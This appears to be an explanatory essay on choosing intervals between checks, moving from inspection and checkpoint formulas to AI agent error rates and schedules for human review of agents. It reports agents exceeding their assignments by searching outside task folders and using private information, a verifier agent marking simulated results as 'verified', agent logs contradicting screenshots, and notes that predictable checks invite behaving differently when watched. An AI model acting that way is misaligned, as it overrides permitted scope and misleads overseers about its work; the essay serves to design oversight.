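The best gap between checks balances the time checks take against the damage errors do before anyone notices them. A manager who can roughly estimate both can calculate the gap with a short formula. The formula assumes that errors are accidental, so it suits machines and honest mistakes, but a worker who might slack off between checks needs a different schedule.

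### The square-root rule

Suppose the handler is working full time on the flooded factory, and the supervisor looks at her work every T hours. Each check costs c, so checking costs c/T per hour. She makes new errors at a rate of λ per hour, and each one costs h for every hour it goes unnoticed. An error can happen at any point between two checks, so on average it waits T/2 hours for the next one and costs hT/2. Unnoticed errors therefore cost λhT/2 per hour, and the total cost per hour is

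c/T + λhT/2

A longer gap makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, to zero gives the best gap:

T* = √(2c/(λh))

At that gap the two parts are equal, and the total comes to √(2cλh) per hour.

For example, we can measure everything in hours of the supervisor's time and count an hour of the handler's rework as equal to an hour of his. A check takes the supervisor 15 minutes, so c is 0.25. The handler makes one error every ten hours, so λ is 0.1. Each hour an error goes unnoticed creates an hour of rework, so h is 1. The best gap is then √5, or about 2.2 hours.

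| Gap between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Cost of unnoticed errors, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2.2 hours | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 4 hours | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 8 hours | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Compared with the best schedule, checking every hour costs about a third more, and checking every eight hours costs nearly twice as much. For her small, separate claims, an unnoticed error might cost only a tenth as much per hour. The best gap would then be about seven hours, close to the daily check-in the supervisor already holds.

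Because of the square root, the best gap changes proportionally less than the error rate. If the handler makes half as many errors, the best gap grows by only 41%, to 3.2 hours. If the gap doubled instead, unnoticed errors would do as much harm per hour as before, because there would be half as many but each would wait twice as long to be caught. The smaller increase is better because it catches errors sooner than doubling would.

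The supervisor doesn't need precise estimates. A gap twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%, and misjudging the error rate by a factor of two raises it by only about 6%. He also doesn't need to know how long an error takes to correct, if that time doesn't depend on when he finds it.

The rule also works when the gap is counted in steps. In a chain of dependent steps with a 1% chance of error at each, a check that takes as much work as two steps is worth doing every 20 steps. An operator could use the same calculation for an AI agent, but would first have to measure the agent's error rate.

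The rule simplifies by adding up the damage from each error separately. If the handler has already entered the wrong date of loss, a second error in the same calculation may do no extra harm, because she will have to redo that calculation anyway. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter on the reliability of machines, gives an exact formula for this case. With the numbers above, and if the correction itself takes no time, the best gap is 2.4 hours instead of 2.2. The difference is larger when errors are more frequent relative to checks.

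### Generators, control charts and computer crashes

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for machines. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, credits Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with the original problem of how often to inspect an industrial system that can fail without anyone noticing. A hospital's standby generator, for example, can stay broken for weeks until somebody tests it or the power goes out, much as a wrong date can stay in a file until somebody reads it.

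*Inspection Policies* points out that the rule has the same form as the classic formula for ordering stock. Ordering more often raises a shop's delivery costs but lowers its storage costs. The supervisor's checks correspond to deliveries, and undiscovered errors correspond to stored goods.

Factories also had to decide how often to check their production lines. A worker measures a few items from the line and plots their average on a control chart. If the average falls outside set limits, the worker looks for a cause, such as a worn tool. *The Economic Design of X̄ Charts used to Maintain Current Control* (Duncan, 1956) presents a model for finding the cheapest way to run such a chart. The model sets the gap between samples, the number of items in each sample and the width of the limits, as explained in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* (Goel, Jain and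 Wu, 1968). When results are noisy, these choices should be made together. Measuring one item every hour could raise many false alarms, as the weekly reports on four customers would have done for the plumber, while a larger sample twice a day might raise few.

Computer operators use the rule to decide how often to save their work. If a program crashes after six hours, they can restart it from a recent saved copy, or checkpoint, instead of from the beginning. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the same square-root formula and applied it to an IBM 360/50. Saving took 15 seconds and the average time between failures was 14.72 hours, so the best gap between saves was about 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the result for fifty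 years.

Young assumed that the operator notices a crash immediately, so the lost work is whatever the computer did since the last save, which is half a gap on average. When an error is hidden, the lost work is whatever the worker did between the error and the next check, which is also half a gap on average. The formula is the same, but a save can't replace a check. If the handler saves the factory file every 20 minutes, she will have many copies with the wrong date in them. Saved copies reduce rework once the supervisor finds the error, because the handler can go back to the last good one.

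Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, tested the simple rule in simulations where each save took five minutes. The rule's simple model of lost time worked well with one interruption a day, began to fail with one every six hours, and failed completely with one every 15 minutes. But even in the worst case, the simplest version of Daly's own formula lengthened the whole run by less than 5%. That version is equivalent to Young's formula except where saves take very long compared with the time between interruptions. The rule is a reasonable guide as long as the gap is short compared with the usual time between errors.

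### When the damage speeds up

Under the basic rule, an error that goes unnoticed for eight hours does eight times as much damage as one that goes unnoticed for an hour. That is plausible while one person is working on one file. But if the handler sends the wrong date of loss to the accountant and then to the lawyer, and each of them passes work to others, more people build on the error every hour and the damage grows faster and faster.

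A simple way to describe this is to let the cost be at², where t is the time the error goes unnoticed. If errors are equally likely at any point in the gap, the average of t² is T²/3, so the total cost per hour is c/T + λaT²/3. The best gap is

T* = (3c/(2λa))^(1/3)

With the same values of c and λ, and with a equal to 1, the best gap is about 1.6 hours and the time lost is 0.24 hours per hour of work, which isn't very different from before. But waiting too long now wastes much more time. Checking every eight hours loses 2.2 hours per hour of work, about nine times the minimum, because an eight-hour-old error requires 64 hours of rework. So when a manager doesn't know how quickly damage will spread, it is safer to check too often than too seldom.

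Halving the error rate now lengthens the best gap by only 26%. A more reliable worker still needs fairly frequent checks if other people start using her work straight away. The supervisor could also slow the damage by asking the handler not to circulate the date until he has confirmed it.

### When checks miss errors or take longer

The basic rule assumes that the supervisor catches every error at the next check. If each check has only a 50% chance of catching an error that is still there, errors go uncaught for one and a half gaps on average instead of half a gap. The best gap then falls from 2.2 hours to 1.3, and the cost rises from 0.22 to 0.39 per hour.

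He might do better to check more thoroughly. If a half-hour check would catch everything, he could do one every 3.2 hours, with a loss of 0.32. That is less than he loses with the quick checks, even though each check takes twice as long.

More frequent checks don't help if the supervisor misses the same error every time. If he misunderstands the insurer's excess rule, he will approve the same mistake in a worker's files at ten o'clock and again at noon. The insurer then needs a second reviewer or a different kind of check. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact method for setting schedules when tests take time and can miss failures, but a manager would still have to find out how often his own checks miss errors. He could do this by planting a few known errors in old files and counting how many the reviewer finds.

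Checks may also take longer after a longer gap, because there is more to read. This doesn't change the best gap if reading time is proportional to the amount of work, because the supervisor reads the same number of pages in a week however he divides them up. In that case, c should include only the fixed part of each check, such as finding the file and remembering what the case is about. If that takes five of his 15 minutes, c is five minutes and the best gap falls to 1.3 hours.

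Reading time may grow faster than that, because a whole day's work on the factory claim is harder to follow than four separate pieces of it. If so, the best gap is even shorter. If he reads only a sample, each check takes about the same time however long the gap is, but he will miss more.

The handler may also have to stop work during a check. Nakagawa (1980) credits Luss and Kander with a model for machines that accounts for the length of a check. In the example, if the handler waits 15 minutes while he reads, her time counts too, so c doubles to 0.5 and the best gap becomes 3.2 hours.

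### Damage that nobody can undo

Some errors have no rework cost because nobody can redo the work. If the hospital's generator is broken when the power fails, repairing it the next day won't help the patients who needed it. The hospital can instead decide how much risk it will accept and choose the longest gap between checks that keeps the risk within that limit. Nakagawa analyses a standby generator this way.

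If a hospital tests its backup generator every T hours and repairs any fault as soon as a test finds it, a generator with an hourly failure rate of λ will be broken for about λT/2 of the time. To keep that fraction at or below ε, the gap T must be no longer than 2ε/λ. A generator that fails once in 10,000 hours on average needs a test every 200 hours, or about every eight days, if the hospital wants at most a 1% chance that it is broken when the power fails. Halving the failure rate doubles the permissible gap.

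The handler usually knows when she is about to do something she can't undo, whereas a power cut can come at any time. If the insurer can't recover a payment, the supervisor should check it just before it goes out, because a check every two hours won't help if she sends the money ten minutes after he leaves.

Checks at natural stopping points can also take less work. Young notes that operators who save only at the end of steps that vary in length won't always hit the best interval exactly. Since a slightly wrong gap does little harm, the supervisor can usually wait until the handler has finished a calculation.

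### When the error rate changes

A new handler makes more errors than an experienced one, and an old machine fails more often than a new one. *Inspection Policies* derives a rule that the frequency of checks should be proportional to the square root of the error rate. If a handler makes errors four times as often in her first month as she does later, her supervisor should check her work twice as often that month. The gaps between checks on a machine should shorten as it wears out. In one of the chapter's examples, the first gap is more than four times as long as the fourteenth.

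Managers seldom know the error rate in advance. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a schedule that protects against the worst case when the probability of failure is unknown. A manager can also use the result of each check to set the next gap. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) analyses charts in which the time until the next sample depends on the result of the last one. The supervisor could return after an hour if he finds a mistake and after three hours if he doesn't. One mistake may only be bad luck, but an extra check to find out takes only 15 minutes.

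### When the worker knows the schedule

A fixed schedule is of little use against someone who wants to hide a failure and can repair it in time. Unlike a generator, a handler can anticipate the next check. If the supervisor always comes at four o'clock, the handler can read her file carefully at half past three and take less care in the morning. Viscolani gives the example of a taxpayer who starts paying tax again just before an inspection he knows about, and so pays on only a small part of his business.

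Random checks remove this opportunity, but they find errors more slowly. Suppose the supervisor rolls a die at the end of every hour and checks whenever he gets a six, which averages one check every six hours. An error will then wait about six hours on average, because the chance of a check each hour is the same however long ago he last checked. With a check exactly every six hours, it would wait three hours on average. Viscolani's analysis also finds that the average delay equals the average gap when checks arrive randomly at a constant rate.

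The cost per hour becomes c/T + λhT, where T is now the average gap. In the factory example, the best average gap falls to 1.6 hours and the cost rises from 0.22 to 0.32. Surprise checks therefore raise the cost of supervision by 41%, which is worthwhile only if they make the handler more careful. If her errors are honest mistakes, a regular schedule is better. Similarly, an operator has little reason to hide the schedule from an AI agent unless the agent behaves differently when it expects a check.

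The supervisor could compromise by checking once in every fixed period, at a random moment. An error then waits 7/12 of a period on average, which is only slightly longer than with regular checks. The weakness is that if the period is a day, the handler knows after a check on Monday morning that the supervisor won't be back until Tuesday.

### Random, scheduled or both

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, use a mathematical model to work out when each kind of inspection is best. In the model, a regulator inspects a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely, and quality tends to persist. The public learns the firm's quality only when the regulator pays for an inspection, and the firm earns more when the public thinks well of it. A handler whose reputation at work depends on what her supervisor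 finds is in a similar position to the firm.

If the regulator only wants the firm to make an effort, random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest. A distant inspection is a weak incentive, because the firm cares less about distant rewards and its quality may have changed by then. Suppose an inspection a year away is 37% as strong an incentive as one today, and the firm needs at least 50% to keep working hard. With scheduled inspections, the incentive is weakest just after each one, so the regulator has to inspect about every eight months. The incentive is then stronger than necessary later in each period. Random inspections keep the incentive constant, and by the model's formulas an average of one a year is enough.

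If the regulator mainly wants information, a schedule is better. A random inspection may come a week after the last, when there is little new to learn, or may not come for years. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which undergo one type of check every 400 to 600 flight hours. Airlines presumably have their own strong reasons to keep planes safe, so inspectors are mainly looking for faults that nobody knows about.

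Where both purposes matter, the best policy can combine a fixed gap with random checks. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, because its quality probably hasn't changed much. When the period ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms that are due and adds the others to a list, from which it picks at random. The insurer could do the same with its 40 handlers. After a thorough review, a handler might have two weeks without another. A supervisor would then review some of the handlers who are due and add the others to a list, drawing names from it at random each day.

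The gap before the next check can depend on the last result. Varas and colleagues report that English school inspectors visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five. In their model, this schedule makes sense if information is more valuable when performance is bad.

In the model, scheduled inspections work better when they are cheap, because a regulator who wants information will then inspect so often that the firm has no chance to slacken. Random ones work better when inspections are expensive, when effort is costly to the firm, or when quality changes so quickly that the firm can raise it just for an inspection. Lazear (2006), whom Varas and colleagues cite, concluded nearly the opposite about cost, that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive. They probably differ because Varas and colleagues require full effort at all times, while Lazear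 asks how to get the most compliance from limited resources. If the supervisor has time for only one check a month, a random check may be too unlikely to worry anybody. He would do better to announce that he will check every payment above £50,000 and accept some carelessness on the rest.

Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which companies that American safety inspectors visited at random had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies they didn't visit. This is some evidence that random inspections work, but it compares them with no inspections, so it can't show that scheduled visits would have worked less well. The theory leaves out fines, which Varas and colleagues expect would favour scheduled inspections, and any resentment that surprise visits cause.

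Surprise also matters less if people report their own mistakes. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspector who wants people both to follow the rules and to admit when they haven't. In the model, scheduled inspections that are suspended while someone is reporting a problem can achieve the highest possible compliance. When a handler tells her supervisor that she has used the wrong date, he doesn't have to find the error himself, and it goes unnoticed for almost no time. She is more likely to tell him if the errors she reports don't count against her in December.

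## How quickly does an unattended AI agent go wrong?

An AI agent that nobody checks may fail within minutes or work correctly for many hours, depending mainly on the task. On tidy software tests, a leading model from spring 2026 succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. On real work inside AI companies, agents seem to fail about one time in five at tasks that would take a person 9 to 16 minutes. An operator choosing a review interval can therefore use the published figures only as a starting point and needs an error rate for his own kind of work.

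### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a given success rate. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR mostly pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those success rates.

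A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, measured by how long they would take a person, not how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast as a person does a 16-hour task in four hours. If its operator leaves it running from six in the evening until eight the next morning, it goes unchecked for the equivalent of 56 hours of human work.

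*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions and actions it requires, which can differ greatly between two tasks that each take a person an hour. The paper also reports that the software around a model, which calls the tools and stores the notes, often limits the length of task an agent can finish. The same model may therefore have different error rates in two products.

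### Testing a constant error rate

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than doing any single step. The simplest explanation is that an agent runs a constant risk of error, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested this in 2025 and described agents as having a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If an agent completes half the tasks that take a person H hours, it should complete a quarter of those that take 2H hours and a fraction 0.5^(t/H) of those that take t hours. This is the p^t formula for dependent steps, with time in place of steps.

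If the error rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because the fraction reaches 0.8 when t/H is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32.

METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on its older set of tasks, meaning the model is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. If the model's error rate were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

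The same test can be applied to other models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's results for two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that this model has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts its 80% horizon on METR's chart at four hours.

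| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Measured 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours | 4 hours | at most 0.25 |

All four models fall short of the prediction, but the measurements are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Even 110 minutes would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, still longer than the one measured, so noise in the 50% figure alone probably doesn't explain the gap. It could explain the gap for the other three models. For example, Mythos Preview's interval started at 8.5 hours, which would predict an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours, less than the four hours it achieved. The models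 also faced largely the same tasks, so four shortfalls are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

A model's measured horizon can also change even if the model stays the same. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected earlier values. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

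The longest time horizons are the least certain because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated how long the others would take.

### Why agents fall short at 80%

The most likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed on all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

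A mixture like this lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent averages one fatal error every ten hours on half its tasks and one every half hour on the other half. Its 50% horizon is 67 minutes. A constant error rate would predict an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, but the actual one is 14 minutes, because the hard tasks start to fail almost at once.

An operator can learn more from which kinds of task an agent fails at than from its average error rate. Rerunning the agent is a poor check on those tasks, because it will probably fail again.

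The error rate could also change during a task. If agents made most of their errors early, while working out what the task required, the 80% horizon would again be less than a third of the 50% horizon. If the error rate rose as they worked, the ratio would be above a third, and it would be 0.57 if the rate rose in proportion to the time worked. The gap is therefore not evidence that agents get worse over a long run, though differences between tasks could be hiding such an effect.

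Some of the gap may come from how the horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 all lie in that range, where a small change in an agent's success rate can change its horizon a lot. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is well outside the range, and its ratio is the closest to 0.32. One model isn't enough to confirm this explanation, but it makes Opus 4.5's 27 minutes look less alarming.

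### From a horizon to an error rate

Assuming a constant error rate gives a rough estimate, though it is wrong in detail. On that assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours makes an average of one fatal error in work that would take a human 23 hours (16 divided by ln 2). If the agent works four times as fast as a human, that is about one fatal error every six hours. Fatal errors are those that ruin the result, and the agent may make others and correct them.

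Many operators need agents to succeed more than 80% of the time. The insurer probably wouldn't let an agent pay claims if it got one in five wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If the error rate were constant, the 99% horizon would be 1.45% of the 50% horizon, or about 14 minutes of human work for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The true figure may well be lower, because agents already fall short of the constant-rate prediction at 80%.

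### Real work is harder

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. Most office work is messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Naam estimates from figures published by OpenAI and Google that agents working inside those companies succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the error rate is constant, agents would fail once for every 72 minutes of human work at OpenAI and once for every 40 minutes at Google. The same calculation for Mythos Preview, which has a four-hour 80% horizon, gives one failure for every 18 hours.

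The comparison exaggerates the difference because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR would count as two hours might count as 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam, who was arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, which involves some guesswork. But even after a tenfold correction, real work still looks harder than the tests.

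The difficulty persists with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

METR has also started to test less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though some abilities continued to improve exponentially. These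 weaknesses matter for supervision because errors of judgement are also the hardest for a reviewer to spot, and a badly chosen research question may look fine for months.

### How long runs fail

A success rate doesn't show when an agent went wrong or whether anyone could have noticed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. Claude, an AI model, read the record of each run and labelled where the error began and how it spread, with more than one label allowed per run.

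| How the run failed | Runs (of 95) | What it might look like in a claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the agent keeps an error and reuses it | 74 | It enters the wrong flood date and works out the policy limit from it |
| Repeated exposure: more steps give more chances to err | 38 | It reads 300 invoices correctly and misreads the next |
| Drift: the work moves away from the goal | 36 | It was to settle the claim, and ends up writing a report on flood risk |
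| Cascade: one error sets off others | 23 | Three other agents use its wrong figure and each makes a new mistake |

A constant error rate describes repeated exposure well. Contamination, which is a compounding error, was about twice as common.

Retained errors can also make new ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in models that don't write out their reasoning first. The error rate of such models would rise during a run, but contamination can ruin a run even if the error rate stays constant.

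The errors usually began early. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error began 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. The errors may look earlier than they really were, because an agent that has gone wrong often repeats itself, which makes the run longer. Even so, checking the plan early would have caught many of these errors before much work depended on them.

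In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. According to Claude's labels, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could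 have caught the error in 74% of runs. That figure is an informed guess, because nobody reran the agents with such a judge.

The study has other weaknesses. No person has checked a sample of Claude's labels, although in 59% of cases Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of where human researchers had. All the runs had failed, so the study can't show how often agents recover from an error. Many runs were also short, with a median of nine steps in the largest group, so the study is better evidence of how agents fail than of what happens over several days.

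### An error that nobody corrected

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows how easily an agent can go wrong. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited.

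For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing downloaded and the account still under the wrong name. Two results on the agent's screen contained evidence of the mistake. A supervisor who looked in after five minutes would probably have noticed that Alex had received no message. Restarting the agent from a saved copy would not have restored the account name, because that change was in the company's system.

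The same thing can happen over much longer runs. In Vending-Bench (2025), a test by Andon Labs, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (short pieces of text), far more than anyone would read. Every model in the original test had some runs that derailed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. A misread delivery date is a small error at first, but if the agent then assumes the missing stock was sold or stolen, it will make a series of sensible decisions about a problem that doesn't exist. The models are now old, so the result is better evidence of how such errors grow than of how often current agents make them.

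### Do agents check less as they go on?

A worker who has done the same job many times may stop checking the details. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) looked for a similar pattern in AI agents, following them as medical researchers follow a group of patients. They gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 data-analysis tasks without telling them how much to check. They recorded whether each agent looked at the data before choosing how to analyse it, for instance by checking that body mass figures were in valid units.

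Agents checked the data on 83% of the first ten tasks and 68% of the last ten, but wrong or missing answers fell from 31% to 29%. The agents may have skipped checks they no longer needed rather than grown careless. They also did the tasks in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier or had less to check.

After adjusting for the model and the task, Jiang and Colditz found that agents that had checked more on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong. Each standard deviation of extra checking was associated with 18% lower odds of a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 2% to 33%). The study was observational, so something else may have made some agents both more thorough and more accurate. Even if checking was the cause, the benefit was modest. If every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did, there would have been about 7% fewer wrong answers, lowering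 the overall error rate from 30% to about 28%.

When two agents used the same model on the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If every answer had carried the same 30% risk of being wrong, that would have happened in 42% of pairs. The lower observed rate fits METR's finding that much of an agent's success depends on which task it gets. Comparing two agents' answers would therefore reveal some errors but miss those that both make.

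In a second study, Jiang and Colditz followed 200 agents through 18 tasks and recorded how often they went beyond their assignment, for example by searching the system outside their task folder or using private information they had found. This happened in 18% of tasks, and the rate hardly changed from the first tasks to the last. About a third of the agents did it at least once. An operator can't assume that an agent that has kept to its assignment for a few tasks will do so on the next.

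## How often should a person review a long-running AI agent?

A person should probably check an agent's work soon after it starts, less often while the work stays sound, and always just before the agent takes an irreversible action. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on supervising people. It comes from short tasks, and in two of the three main studies another AI model did the reviewing.

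### What operators do now

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research "intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, the company hopes to build an automated AI researcher that is also meant to work under human supervision.

An operator can't tell from that description how often to review an agent, because human direction could mean anything from setting the task and reading the result to correcting the agent every hour.

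In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build and run AI agents and found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents have improved since then, so the share may now be lower.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supervise it differently as they gain experience. In early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

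These two trends make sense together if newcomers approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work. The Decoder lists more ambitious tasks among the likely reasons the longest runs have grown, and harder tasks would give people more reasons to interrupt. The comparison may also make the agent look more reliable than it is, since people who found it unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

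Even so, long unattended runs were rare. The median turn (the agent's work between consecutive user messages) lasted about 45 seconds. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, although that was nearly double the figure three months earlier.

Approving every action is the most frequent kind of check, and it doesn't seem to work very well. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the actions were probably safe, so the 97% figure doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on several plans.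 In its own evaluation of the product, it reports that automatic approval did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

Approving actions also does little to catch errors in the work itself. Suppose the insurer's agent asks to open the policy file, run a calculation and save a draft letter. The operator approves all three actions because each is harmless, but the letter contains the wrong date of loss, and nobody will find that error without reading the letter.

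### When an extra check saves time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, offer a way to calculate when that reading is worthwhile. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same four stages:

1. Confirm: compare the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, go through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error.
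3. Correct: tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

The agents' accounts of their own work were unreliable. In one booking, the agent logged a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. An operator who read only the log would have approved that booking.

Zhou and colleagues' model gives each step its own chance of success and each stage its own duration. Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time needed from there to the end of the task is

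T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m between the two checks. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if all later checks come at the best points. If the check finds no error, the person carries on from j. If the first error was at step m, she spends time diagnosing, correcting and redoing it, and can then be sure only of the work up to step m − 1. Because each V depends on later ones, the program starts at the end of the task and works backwards.

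The paper gives an example with five steps, which succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming the work, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time, say a minute. The calculation leaves out the time to explain a correction, because every error needs a correction no matter when the person finds it.

When only step 5 is left, confirming it takes a minute. There is a 15% chance of an error, which adds a minute for diagnosis and a minute for redoing the step, and then the person has to confirm it again. The expected time is therefore V = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V), which gives 1.53 minutes.

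With steps 4 and 5 left, she could check after each one, which would take an expected 3.06 minutes. If she checks only after step 5, she has one fewer confirmation to do. Diagnosing an error and redoing the work would take longer, but the expected time falls to 2.39 minutes. She should therefore skip the check after step 4.

Zhou and colleagues report that once she has verified step 1, the best times to check are after steps 2, 3 and 5. Working through the printed formula from the start of the task gives checks only after steps 2 and 5, so their program may include something that the formula leaves out. In both versions, the longest unchecked stretch comes at the end, after the two least reliable steps.

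The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model's best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right. When the agent got 99% right, the best schedule had a single check, after all 16 steps. The square-root rule gives a similar gap of about 14 steps for the same durations.

### Testing the model with people

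Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task took 8 to 16 steps. The researchers kept the agent's speed constant and planted errors copied from real agents. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once checking on the model's schedule and once checking only at the end.

With the model's schedule, people finished in 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a saving of 13.54%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks cut completion time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

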